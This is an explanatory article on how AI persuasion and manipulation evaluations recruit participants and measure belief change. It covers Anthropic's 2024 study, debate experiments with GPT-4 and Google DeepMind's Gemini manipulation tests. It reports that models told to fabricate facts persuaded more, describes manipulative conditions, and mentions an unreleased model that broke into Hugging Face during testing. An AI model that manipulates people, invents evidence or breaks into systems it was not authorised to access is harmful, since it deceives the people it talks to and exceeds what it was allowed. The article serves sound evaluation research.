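# Recruiting people who disagree in evaluations of AI persuasion

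## What persuasion evaluations measure and where their participants come from

A persuasion evaluation measures how far an AI model changes people's beliefs or actions. AI companies, universities and government institutes run these evaluations on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doctors need persuasion to get patients to stop smoking, but fraudsters and people running disinformation campaigns need it too. A chatbot can try to persuade a great many people at once, so testers want to know how good a given model is at it. They usually ask volunteers what they think about a claim, have the model argue for it, and then ask them again.

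How much volunteers change their minds depends on the model, on what they believed at the start, and on how much they cared about it.

### The standard experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can persuade people that a city should close its centre to private cars. With small variations, most teams would proceed like this:

1. They recruit participants, usually through an online platform where people sign up to do short tasks for money.
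2. Each participant rates the claim from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).
3. A computer assigns each participant at random either to the model or to a control group.
4. People in the first group chat with the model, which has instructions to argue for the closure. People in the control group read a neutral text, or chat about something else.
5. Everyone rates the claim again.
6. The team explains what the study was about and corrects anything false that the model told people.

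Google DeepMind (2026) uses the same order in its tests and adds tasks after the second rating to see whether people act on their new view.

The people in step 1 are a *convenience sample*, meaning the team chose them because they were easy to reach. A thousand panel members who took part for the fee may be more used to chatbots, and less attached to their cars, than the city's voters. The advertisement they answered might have described the study as "a survey about city life" without mentioning that a chatbot would argue with them. This kind of false or incomplete description is called a *cover story*.

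Step 2 records the *prior view*, what a participant believed before the model argued for the claim. Someone who answers 20 is an *opponent*, because she disagrees with the claim the model argues for. Her answer is weak evidence of how firmly she holds her position. One person might answer 20 after a few seconds' thought, while another does so because she drives a delivery van through the centre every day and has joined a campaign against the closure. They differ in *strength of view*, meaning how certain they are, how much the issue matters to them and how far it is part of their identity. To measure strength, a team has to ask further questions.

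Suppose the second rating averages 58 among people who talked to the model and 50 in the *control group*, who got no persuasion or a weaker kind. The difference of 8 is the *percentage-point effect*. Comparing the two groups is safer than comparing each person's first and second answers, because answers drift even without persuasion. A participant who gave a 5 in an irritable moment will probably give a higher rating next time. This *regression to the mean* is a particular problem in studies of committed opponents, which have to select people for their extreme answers. Random assignment spreads those people evenly across both groups, so the drift affects both averages and cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other.

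A *demand effect* is harder to remove by subtraction. It arises when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to match. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that keeps praising car-free streets has a good clue to what the researcher wants. The subtraction leaves the demand effect in the result because participants who chatted about cooking don't have that clue.

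An average shift also doesn't show who moved or where they ended up. A participant who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, so a sample full of such people will produce a small effect however good the arguments are. This is called a *ceiling effect*. *Conversion* means crossing the midpoint of the scale. A person who goes from 45 to 55 converts by moving 10 points, while an opponent who goes from 10 to 40 moves three times as far and still disagrees. One model can therefore produce a larger average shift while another produces more conversions.

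Step 6 is the *debriefing*. Some teams then ask participants for a third rating weeks later. If the 8-point effect has shrunk to 4 points, *retention* is 50 per cent.

### Persuasion and manipulation

An 8-point effect could come from rational persuasion or from manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use persuasion as the broad term for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. A model could move a participant from 40 to 48 rationally, by citing a real measurement of air pollution in the city centre, or manipulatively, by making one up. Because the ratings would be the same, Akbulut and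 colleagues count manipulative cues in the conversations separately, and call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" even though manipulation is their subject. Whether a change of mind is harmful depends on whether it goes against the person's own interests. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in a study, so they measure small, low-stakes changes and take them as a sign of larger ones.

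### Who runs the tests, and why

Several large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for in new models and what they will do if they find them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative described an accompanying new suite of evaluations with human participants. Results for Gemini 3 Pro appeared in its model card, the safety summary released with a model.

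Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) retains the threshold in its April 2026 version. A model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, to a degree that would plausibly add harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change considerably. It recommends only moderate security for such a model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to run a copy), reasoning that harm from manipulation would unfold relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. The definition does not specify how many percentage points beliefs must shift or whose beliefs must change, so evaluators have to decide whether 8 points among mildly interested panel members is "substantial".

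In the European Union, the pressure comes from regulators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary route to compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers who follow the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a meeting with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, where the European Commission's AI Office discussed using information about models' real-world behaviour to complement tests before release. This could matter more for persuasion than for most risks, because ordinary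 users come to a chatbot with views and purposes that a paid panel may not share.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the first version of the framework, persuasion was one of four tracked risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It did not explain in the announcement which of these tests persuasion fails. The last seems most likely, because opinions shift gradually and can shift back. If so, OpenAI and Google made much the same observation about manipulation, but OpenAI dropped the category while Google kept it with lighter security.

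OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. None of these requires measuring effects on volunteers. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue, or as a matter for its usage rules.

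In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was revising the framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It did so because its Astra model might have reached the critical level of cyber capability, and because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published that September. The seven-point safety overview at the front of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects such as cyber capability, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring, but not persuasion.

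The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also contributed to that card. Its alignment tests checked whether Astra would attack outside software projects during a hacking exercise and whether it would sabotage safety research. The Institute has studied persuasion in separate experiments on survey panels.

### Anthropic's 2024 study

These rules don't determine which claims a model should argue for, or with whom. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an early and influential set of answers in April 2024, in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* by Esin Durmus and colleagues. The models it tested are long obsolete, and participants read a single written argument instead of holding a conversation. But the study used the familiar design, in which participants give a rating, encounter an argument, and then give a second rating.

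Anthropic's team picked 28 topics and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each, making 56 claims. They chose complex, emerging issues such as the moderation of online content, ethical rules for space exploration and the proper use of AI-generated material. They expected people to have less settled opinions on these issues, and so to be easier to persuade, than on familiar, polarised controversies, where entrenched opinions might shrink the effect. The study involved 3,832 people. Anthropic describes no step that selected them for their prior views, so it appears to have relied on the choice of claims to get less settled opinions.

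That was a sensible choice because the team mainly wanted to know whether newer models persuade better than older ones. If no participants change their minds, every model scores zero and the models can't be compared. The team could have chosen differently, though. Anthropic itself points to earlier work by Bai and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-3 on six controversial issues, including smoking bans and assault weapons, and found its arguments as persuasive as those written by people.

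For each claim, three participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive author would receive a bonus. The models wrote arguments of the same length under four instructions. One was to convince someone who was undecided, sceptical or even opposed, and another allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings.

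Persuasiveness rose with each model generation, among both small and large models. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The instruction that allowed fabrication produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Most participants either kept their original rating or raised it by one point. One point is a sixth of the scale, so smaller changes of mind may have gone unrecorded.

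As a control, Anthropic had an older model, Claude 2, argue against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes. Participants' ratings hardly changed, which Anthropic took as evidence that inattention and random noise did not produce the main result. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people who know that water freezes at 0°C have no reason to change their rating. They could still easily answer 4 and then 5 on a topic they have never thought about, such as the ethics of space exploration. Participants can also more easily oblige the researcher when either answer is respectable, and Anthropic conceded that some may have reported larger shifts to seem persuadable. A control group that rated the same policy claims twice, reading something irrelevant in between, would have been more informative.

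The control was also the only part of the study that tested views sure to be firm, and those views did not change. This is weak evidence about opponents, because the model was arguing for a claim that nearly everybody knows to be false.

Anthropic also tried using models instead of people to judge how persuasive the arguments were, but the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements, so it kept using volunteers. Later, Google DeepMind recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, and OpenAI based a test on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them.

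The same model can produce different results depending on where the volunteers come from. Suppose a model moves undecided people by 12 points and opponents by 2. In a sample with eight undecided people for every two opponents, the average effect is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2, or 10 points. With the proportions reversed, it is 4. Opponents might instead be easier to persuade, since they have more room to move. If they moved by 12 points and the undecided by 2, the first sample would give 4 and the second 10. A reader who knows only the average cannot tell which group moved more, or predict how the model would do with a different audience. To judge whether an effect of 10 points is dangerous, the reader first needs to know who the participants were.

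## How participants' starting views change the measured effect

A participant can disagree with the model in several senses. Studies that use different senses measure different things, even if they all describe their participants as disagreeing.

### Held, assigned and absent views

The delivery driver who campaigns against closing the city centre holds her view strongly, but someone who vaguely dislikes the idea may give the same rating. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning think people reason partly towards conclusions they already want. If so, the driver should argue against each of the model's points, while the other opponent may not care enough to do so.

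Some researchers create disagreement by assigning participants a side at random. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans through the online panel Prolific for ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before learning which side they had to argue. Their opponent, either another participant or GPT-4, took the opposite side. Someone who liked uniforms might therefore have to argue against them while GPT-4 defended the view that person already held.

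When GPT-4 knew a participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, the odds of the participant ending up in closer agreement with the other side were 81 per cent higher than after a debate between two people. Without those details, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the paper's original claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them, after finding a calculation error. The study still shows that GPT-4 with personal details outperformed human debaters, but not that the details were the reason.

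Assigning positions at random allows a fair comparison of persuaders because it spreads participants' prior views evenly between them. The results are much less informative about persuading people who actually disagree, because they combine participants who were defending their own views with participants who were arguing for a position they didn't hold.

Salvi and colleagues tried to account for the strength of people's views. They sorted their 30 topics into three groups by how far the answers of a separate sample of 60 people lay from neutral. This measures how extreme opinion on a topic tends to be, not how certain a particular debater was or how much she cared. On the topics with the most extreme opinions, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal details over human debaters fell to 64 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error ran from 15 per cent worse than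 human debaters to 216 per cent better, so the effect could have been just as large as on the other topics, and the result does not show that strong views protected people.

Other participants have no view to defend. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. During the quiz, most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. The persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question, chosen at random. Quiz takers gave the answer the persuader argued for 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 per cent with Claude and 35.4 per cent with humans.

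"No view" is only roughly right, because some quiz takers must have known some of the answers. But hardly anyone has a personal stake in a trivia answer. Liu and colleagues point out that giving one up was unlikely to do much harm to participants' relations with other people, which removes some of the usual reasons for resisting an argument. The driver, by contrast, would have to explain her change of mind to the rest of the campaign.

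### Two ways to find people who disagree

A team that wants participants who disagree can choose a claim first, then screen for people who oppose it. It might ask 1,000 panel members about the car-free centre and invite only the 300 who rate it below 40. This is expensive because the team pays for 700 answers it won't use. It also tests persuasion in only one direction. Opponents of a car-free centre may be older than supporters, or drive more, so the result may not hold for supporters who hear a case against it.

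Alternatively, the team can ask each person's view and have the model argue the opposite, so that nearly everyone qualifies. But the model then makes two different cases, and one may be better.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's own positions in two experiments in May 2024. One was about immigration and had 1,862 participants. The other, with 1,819, was about whether teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom. Participants answered three questions on seven-point scales, such as whether the United States should admit more or fewer immigrants, and the average placed them on one side or the other. A computer then assigned them at random to one of these conditions:

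- a single persuasive message, the same in approach for everyone
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 introduced no arguments and asked questions meant to help participants persuade themselves
- a message or a conversation about board games, as a control

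Afterwards they answered the same three questions again. Compared with the control group, participants moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the position GPT-4 had argued for, and their willingness to vote for a candidate who held it rose by a similar amount. Only the motivational interview about immigration had no significant effect on attitudes. Neither tailoring nor direct conversation was measurably more persuasive than the single generic message, though the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 points or more.

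These effects are small, but most participants were hearing a case against their own opinion on a divisive subject. About 27 per cent of participants in the immigration experiment and 29 per cent in the education experiment started out neutral, so GPT-4 had no opposite view to argue. In the education experiment, neutral participants were randomly assigned a direction of argument, while a programming error in the immigration experiment gave all of them an argument for more immigration. The headline effects therefore combine people who disagreed with the argument they heard and people who started out neutral, although Argyle and colleagues also break the results down by starting view.

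### How groups combine into one average

A simple formula shows what such a mixture does to a result:

average effect = sum over all groups of (share of the sample × effect in that group)

In this invented example, a team recruits people without regard to their views on the car-free centre, and gets 30 per cent opponents, 20 per cent neutral people and 50 per cent supporters. The table gives two sets of effects the model might have on them, in percentage points.

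| Group | Share of sample | Effect if opponents move most | Effect if opponents resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 30% | 15 | 5 |
| Neutral | 20% | 10 | 12 |
| Supporters | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 8.5 | 5.9 |

If opponents move most, the average effect is 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8.5 points, which understates the 15-point effect on opponents by almost half. If opponents resist, the average is 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.9 points, slightly more than the 5-point effect on opponents. Any study that assigns claims regardless of participants' prior views, as the UK AI Security Institute's survey experiments do, produces an average that mixes these groups.

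A sample full of agreeable people can therefore make a model look either weaker or stronger than it would be against opponents.

If all three effects were equal, the shares wouldn't matter, and a sample of supporters would produce the same estimate as a sample of opponents. So a team that recruits whoever is available is assuming that the groups respond at least roughly alike.

### Ceilings and floors

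The supporters in the table move only 4 points in both cases, perhaps because of a ceiling effect.

The quiz experiment shows how much participants' starting accuracy can distort a comparison. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right, so accuracy could rise by at most 29.8 points but could fall by 70.2. It rose by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answers and fell by 15.1 when Claude argued for the wrong ones. Measured in points, Claude seems slightly better at misleading people than at helping them. The ranking reverses when the changes are measured as a share of what was possible, because Claude achieved 41 per cent of the possible rise and 22 per cent of the possible fall. It also reverses in a follow-up by Liu and colleagues with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, where accuracy rose by 8.3 points and fell by 17.5, or 34 and 23 per cent of what was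 possible.

Dividing the change by the available room may not be right either. It treats the last few points before the ceiling as no harder to gain than any others, but the people still giving wrong answers at that stage may be unusually stubborn. A careful study would report both the raw change and the change divided by the available room.

The other end of the scale can be a problem with opponents. Suppose the driver rates the closure at 0, "completely disagree". After a long talk with the model, she decides that a closure at weekends might be tolerable, but she still completely disagrees with the claim as written and answers 0 again, so the scale doesn't record the change in her opinion. This could hide real persuasion among the most committed opponents, who are the most likely to pick the lowest answer. More finely graded questions about weekends, delivery exemptions or a trial period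 would detect some of it.

Having the AI argue against each participant's view avoids ceiling effects. A participant at one extreme can move the full length of the scale, and even one near the middle can move about half of it.

### Regression to the mean

Screening for opponents creates a false gain, and its expected size is easy to calculate. A survey question has a *reliability* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest comes from moods, misreadings and careless clicks. If nobody's opinion changes, the expected second rating of a group is:

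population mean + reliability × (group's first rating − population mean)

If a population averages 50 on a question with a reliability of 0.8, and a study selects opponents who average 15, their expected second rating is 50 + 0.8 × (15 − 50), or 22. They would seem to have moved 7 points towards the model's position without talking to the model.

People picked for answering 15 tend to give higher answers when asked again, because the population is concentrated around 50 and more people usually answer 25 than usually answer 5. The group therefore contains more people who were briefly below their usual level than above it, and most of those people return to their usual level the second time.

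A control group removes the false gain if its members pass the same screen. Suppose the team randomly assigns half its opponents to talk to the model and half to talk about cooking. At the second rating, the first half averages 30 and the second half averages 22. A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 15 points, but subtracting the second half's average from the first's gives 8. Ordinary panel members wouldn't work as the control group because nobody selected them for low answers, so their average wouldn't be expected to drift upwards.

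Less reliable questions make the problem worse. With a reliability of 0.6, the same selection produces a false gain of 14 points. Averaging three such questions raises the reliability to about 0.82 and reduces the false gain to about 6 points, if their errors are independent.

A control group matters even more when the model argues against each participant's own view. In a study with one fixed claim and no screening, noise makes opponents drift up and supporters drift down, and the two roughly cancel out. When the model always takes the opposite side, both groups drift towards the model's position, so all of this drift looks like persuasion. Argyle and colleagues measured their effects against people who had read or talked about board games, so their 2.5 to 4 points don't include the drift.

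### Do opposing groups move alike?

Political scientists studied persuasion across party lines well before chatbots could argue. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people on opposing sides respond to persuasive information in the same direction and by about the same amount. For example, an argument for immigration would make both opponents and supporters of immigration a little more favourable to it, leaving the gap between them about as wide as before.

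The strong form of this hypothesis is that the effect is identical for everyone. Coppock admits that this is false, since a large enough experiment will find some difference between groups. The weak form is that information doesn't move groups in opposite directions.

Both forms of the hypothesis apply only to facts and arguments, not to *group cues*, which are messages about who supports a position. Hearing that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. The hypothesis covers a chatbot that argues for car-free streets with pollution data. If the chatbot mentions which party wants car-free streets, it may move the two parties' voters in opposite directions, a reaction that Coppock excludes.

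In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax, and a control group read nothing. Among 860 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. On a scale from 0 to 100, those shifts are about 19 and 9 points.

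Coppock presents this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion, because both groups moved the same way. That is fair if the question is whether the other side can be persuaded at all, but a twofold difference between the groups is large for an evaluation that has to report the size of an effect. With these effects, a sample that was three-quarters Republican would give an average of about 16 points, compared with about 11 for one that was three-quarters Democratic.

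John Sides, a political scientist, raised this difficulty in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), an online discussion of the book. He asked whether it is still parallel persuasion when one party moves two or three times as far as the other, or whether motivated reasoning is holding one side back. Coppock's answer was that equal changes in people's underlying opinions can show up as unequal changes on a survey scale, as when the floor hid the driver's change of mind. Sides acknowledged this point. It may well explain some of the gap, but we can't check that from the ratings alone.

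Jamie Druckman, another critic, objected that the book doesn't measure or manipulate people's motivation, so it can't rule out motivated reasoning. This matters for strength of view because party membership is a poor guide to how much someone cares about, say, tax policy. The average views of two parties can shift in parallel even if the committed members of both hardly change their minds, provided each party has about the same number of them.

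The two experiments with GPT-4 hint that people are harder to persuade when they are more committed to a view. Earlier research had linked immigration attitudes to stronger moral conviction and less flexibility among liberals, and Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-4 moved people with liberal positions further on education than on immigration. They caution that GPT-4's conservative arguments may simply have been better on education. They also asked participants how important the topic was to them, but they broke down the published results by side, not by importance.

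On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary opponents will change their views somewhat, probably roughly as much as everyone else. There is much less evidence about people who have built part of their lives around a position.

### The backfire claim

An older, more pessimistic expectation was that arguments would make opponents more certain of their views. In the 1950s, after studying a cult whose doomsday prediction had failed, Leon Festinger and his colleagues suggested that committed believers who had taken irrevocable steps might become more convinced after a clear refutation. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported a similar effect in the laboratory among people who read mixed evidence on a divisive issue.

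If this *backfire effect* were common, the table would show a negative effect for opponents, and averages would be misleading. If the effect on opponents were −5 points, the average in the second column would fall from 5.9 to 2.9. That is still positive, so readers couldn't tell from it that the model was driving opponents away.

Later work has mostly contradicted the backfire effect. Coppock found no backfire in any of his experiments, and he cites a project by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood that tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and also found none. His book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) calls the effect "rare to nonexistent".

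Weak measurement may explain many of the earlier reports of backfire. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, researchers repeated a 2017 experiment in which corrections of vaccine myths had seemed to strengthen belief in them. They added a rating before the correction and replaced single questions with groups of questions, because unreliable single questions had contributed to apparent backfire in other studies. The backfire did not reappear. Noise can produce apparent backfire through regression to the mean. With a reliability of 0.8, supporters who average 95 on the first rating will average 86 on the second, and researchers without a control group could mistake the 9-point fall for an effect of whatever the supporters read in between. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* cites earlier reviewers who suggested demand effects as another possible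 explanation.

The vaccine experiment mainly tested whether repeating a myth makes it familiar and therefore believable. That is a different mechanism from angry opponents becoming more committed to their views, so the experiment's failure to replicate is only indirect evidence about opponents. The experiments on party and policy are more relevant.

People may also mistake dislike of the speaker for backfire. In an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) imagines a progressive whose uncle argues over dinner for a wall on the Mexican border. Her support for the wall drops from 2 to 1 out of 100, which Coppock attributes to a group cue, because she now associates the wall with people like her uncle. Her liking for him falls from 90 to 8, but her support for other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25. A researcher who asked only how she felt about the conversation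 would conclude that her uncle had failed completely.

Salvi and colleagues also use the word "backfire", but they mean that debaters moved towards the side they had been told to argue. This tended to happen in every condition except GPT-4 with personal details. Regression to the mean can't easily explain it, because sides were assigned at random. Spending ten minutes inventing arguments for school uniforms, for example, may have made uniforms seem more reasonable. A participant who opposes a claim and only has to listen and reply might not react that way.

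### From a convenient sample to everyone else

Coppock's *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments, some with convenience samples and some with nationally representative ones. He concluded that people moved in the direction of the information regardless of background, initial beliefs or ideology. This supports using paid panels to find out whether an argument changes people's views and in which direction.

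The evidence is weaker for applying an effect size measured on one panel to a different group of people. Coppock's team repeated the flat-tax experiment with 518 policy professionals, including journalists, lawyers and political staff. The article moved Republicans among them by 0.52 points and Democrats by 0.29, about half as far as the Mechanical Turk workers in each party. The professionals may have seen the arguments before. An evaluator who tested a model on the online workers to learn whether it could sway government officials would have overestimated its effect.

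Matching a panel to the population helps only with the characteristics the team matches. Argyle and colleagues balanced Republicans and Democrats and roughly followed the census on gender, age and ethnicity. A panel can meet all these quotas and still include too few people who go to council meetings about parking.

A result can change from one sample to another for reasons other than the people in them. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, researchers used Mechanical Turk workers of all ages to follow up a study of undergraduates that had reported backfire. They suspected that the original study's oddly worded corrections had caused the backfire, but they couldn't confirm this, and they noted that the age difference also limited the comparison. To learn how the sample affects the result, a team has to run the same materials on both groups, as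 Coppock did with the tax article.

Survey experiments also make people pay attention to the argument. Coppock and colleagues raised this several times in their discussion, and Sides noted that experiments in natural settings probably produce smaller effects. The volunteers in all these studies had agreed to take part before anyone argued with them, so people who would refuse the conversation are missing from the sample and have zero weight in the formula.

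## Google DeepMind's manipulation evaluation: sorting participants by starting view

A team can also get results for opponents without screening anyone. It recruits whoever is available, chooses which side to argue without looking at their views, and then, when it analyses the data, separates out the people who disagreed. Akbulut and colleagues did this in March 2026 with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, one on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India). About 4,500 of the 10,101 people they recruited through crowd-working platforms were opponents.

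A computer assigned roughly a third of participants to each of three groups. The control group read information cards that favoured one side. The other two groups talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, and Gemini had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. Gemini was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the *goal-only* condition, and to use particular manipulative techniques in the *manipulative* condition.

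### Invented charities, funds and supplements

In the policy experiments, each participant got one of three real policy questions from their own country. Americans might discuss work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, while Indians might discuss whether gig workers should count as employees. After the final rating, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic non-profit presented as a partner in the research. The team had invented the non-profits, and participants couldn't look them up because they had to stay in their browser window throughout.

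In the finance experiments, participants believed they were testing a new investment platform. They split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to Gemini or read the cards, and then split it again. They also got a small bonus, which they could keep or stake on their chosen split in a replay of past markets. The funds and the replay were both made up.

Participants in the health part of the evaluation thought they were testing a health platform. They chose sleep, digestion or inflammation, then compared two fictitious supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects or risks. They could then give up some of their bonus for a trial pack of the one they preferred.

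These cover stories let the team ask people to act on their new views, at what seemed a real cost, without exposing them to a bad investment or an untested pill. But in finance and health, they also meant the "initial belief" was only minutes old. A participant who rated the two sleep supplements at 40 had just read a few lines about each. She hadn't recommended one to her friends or taken it for years, so she could change her mind without admitting to a mistake.

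Some older attitudes probably did influence these choices. Someone cautious with money will tend to prefer a stable fund, even a made-up one. Akbulut and colleagues asked finance participants about their attitude to risk, and health participants how much they thought about their health, but only after the conversation, when Gemini could already have influenced the answers. They did not ask policy participants in any questionnaire how certain they were of their view or how much the issue mattered to them.

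That leaves about 1,600 opponents in the policy experiments who disagreed with the model or the cards about a real issue, but it is unknown how strongly they disagreed.

### Flips and strengthening

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways, and each participant could count towards only one measure. Participants who disagreed with the model could only "flip", meaning cross the midpoint to the model's side. Those who already agreed with it, or who started at exactly 50, could only "strengthen" their belief, by moving at least half the distance from their first rating to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

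The table applies these rules to some invented participants who hear an argument for the car-free city centre.

| First rating | Second rating | Movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 51 | +6 | Flip |
| 5 | 50 | +45 | No flip |
| 5 | 51 | +46 | Flip |
| 30 | 10 | −20 | No flip |
| 50 | 74 | +24 | No strengthening |
| 90 | 95 | +5 | Strengthening |

Like any count of conversions, the flip rate doesn't measure how far people move. Someone who starts at 45 needs to move 6 points to count, and someone who starts at 5 needs to move 46. (In health, reaching exactly 50 was enough, so the distances were 5 and 45.) Outside health, a person who moves from 5 to 50 has dropped a firm objection but counts the same as someone who didn't move at all. A person who moves from 30 to 10 is also counted this way, so a flip rate can't show whether the model hardened some opponents' views.

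Suppose a model moves every opponent by 20 points. If they start at 35, 40 and 45, the flip rate is 100 per cent, but if they start at 5, 15 and 25, it is zero, even though the model is equally persuasive in both cases. A convenience sample with many lukewarm opponents would make a model look very good at converting people, and a sample of campaigners could make the same model look harmless. Akbulut and colleagues don't break the flips down by starting rating, so we can't tell how many came from people who were nearly neutral.

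Sorting still has advantages over a single average. It reports opponents separately, so supporters near the top of the scale can't dilute their result. It also reduces the ceiling effect, because the strengthening rule depends on how much room a person has left on the scale. The control group went through the same sorting, so regression to the mean should produce about as many flips there as among the people who talked to Gemini. The team could fix most of the remaining problem by also publishing opponents' average movement within bands of starting scores, such as 0 to 20 and 21 to 49.

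### What happened to opponents and supporters

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In policy, 174 opponents who read the cards flipped and 379 didn't, so the odds of flipping were 174 ÷ 379, or 0.46. In the goal-only condition, 232 flipped and 276 didn't, so the odds were 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. An odds ratio of 1 would mean Gemini did no better than the cards. Flips were less than 1.83 times as common in the goal-only condition, since 46 per cent of opponents flipped there, compared with 31 per cent of those who read the cards.

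The table shows the share of eligible participants who flipped or strengthened their belief, with the odds ratio against the cards in brackets.

| Measure | Subject | Cards | Gemini, goal-only | Gemini, manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Flip | Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Flip | Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Strengthening | Policy | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
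| Strengthening | Finance | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Strengthening | Health | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |

In policy and finance, all of Gemini's differences from the cards are statistically significant. In health, Gemini flipped significantly more opponents than the cards did only when it had manipulative instructions, and with goal-only instructions it strengthened beliefs significantly less often than the cards did.

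The policy flips are the most useful result for judging how well a model persuades people who disagree. Nearly half of the opponents who talked to Gemini ended up agreeing with its position, compared with just under a third of those who read the cards. That is a substantial difference for a short conversation about real political questions, though some of the opponents may have started close to the midpoint.

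In the policy domain, Gemini's odds ratios are higher for flips than for strengthening. This doesn't show that opponents were easier to persuade than supporters, because a flip might take 6 points while strengthening from 50 takes 25. Choosing a different threshold could also raise or lower either rate.

The table fits the idea that new preferences are easier to overturn. The cards flipped 46 per cent of opponents in health and 35 per cent in finance, where the products were invented, compared with 31 per cent in policy. With manipulative instructions, Gemini also flipped more opponents in health and finance than in policy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the arguments differed between subjects and opponents may have started closer to the midpoint in some of them. The pattern also fails in the goal-only condition, where Gemini flipped fewer opponents in health than in policy.

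The behavioural results are harder to connect to starting views because Akbulut and colleagues report them for all participants together. On policy topics, 34 per cent of people who read the cards signed a petition for the side the cards had taken. The figure was 39 per cent for goal-only Gemini and 40 per cent for manipulative Gemini. Donations rose from 12 to about 15 per cent, which could be due to chance. These totals don't show whether the extra signatures came from converted opponents or from supporters who became more enthusiastic.

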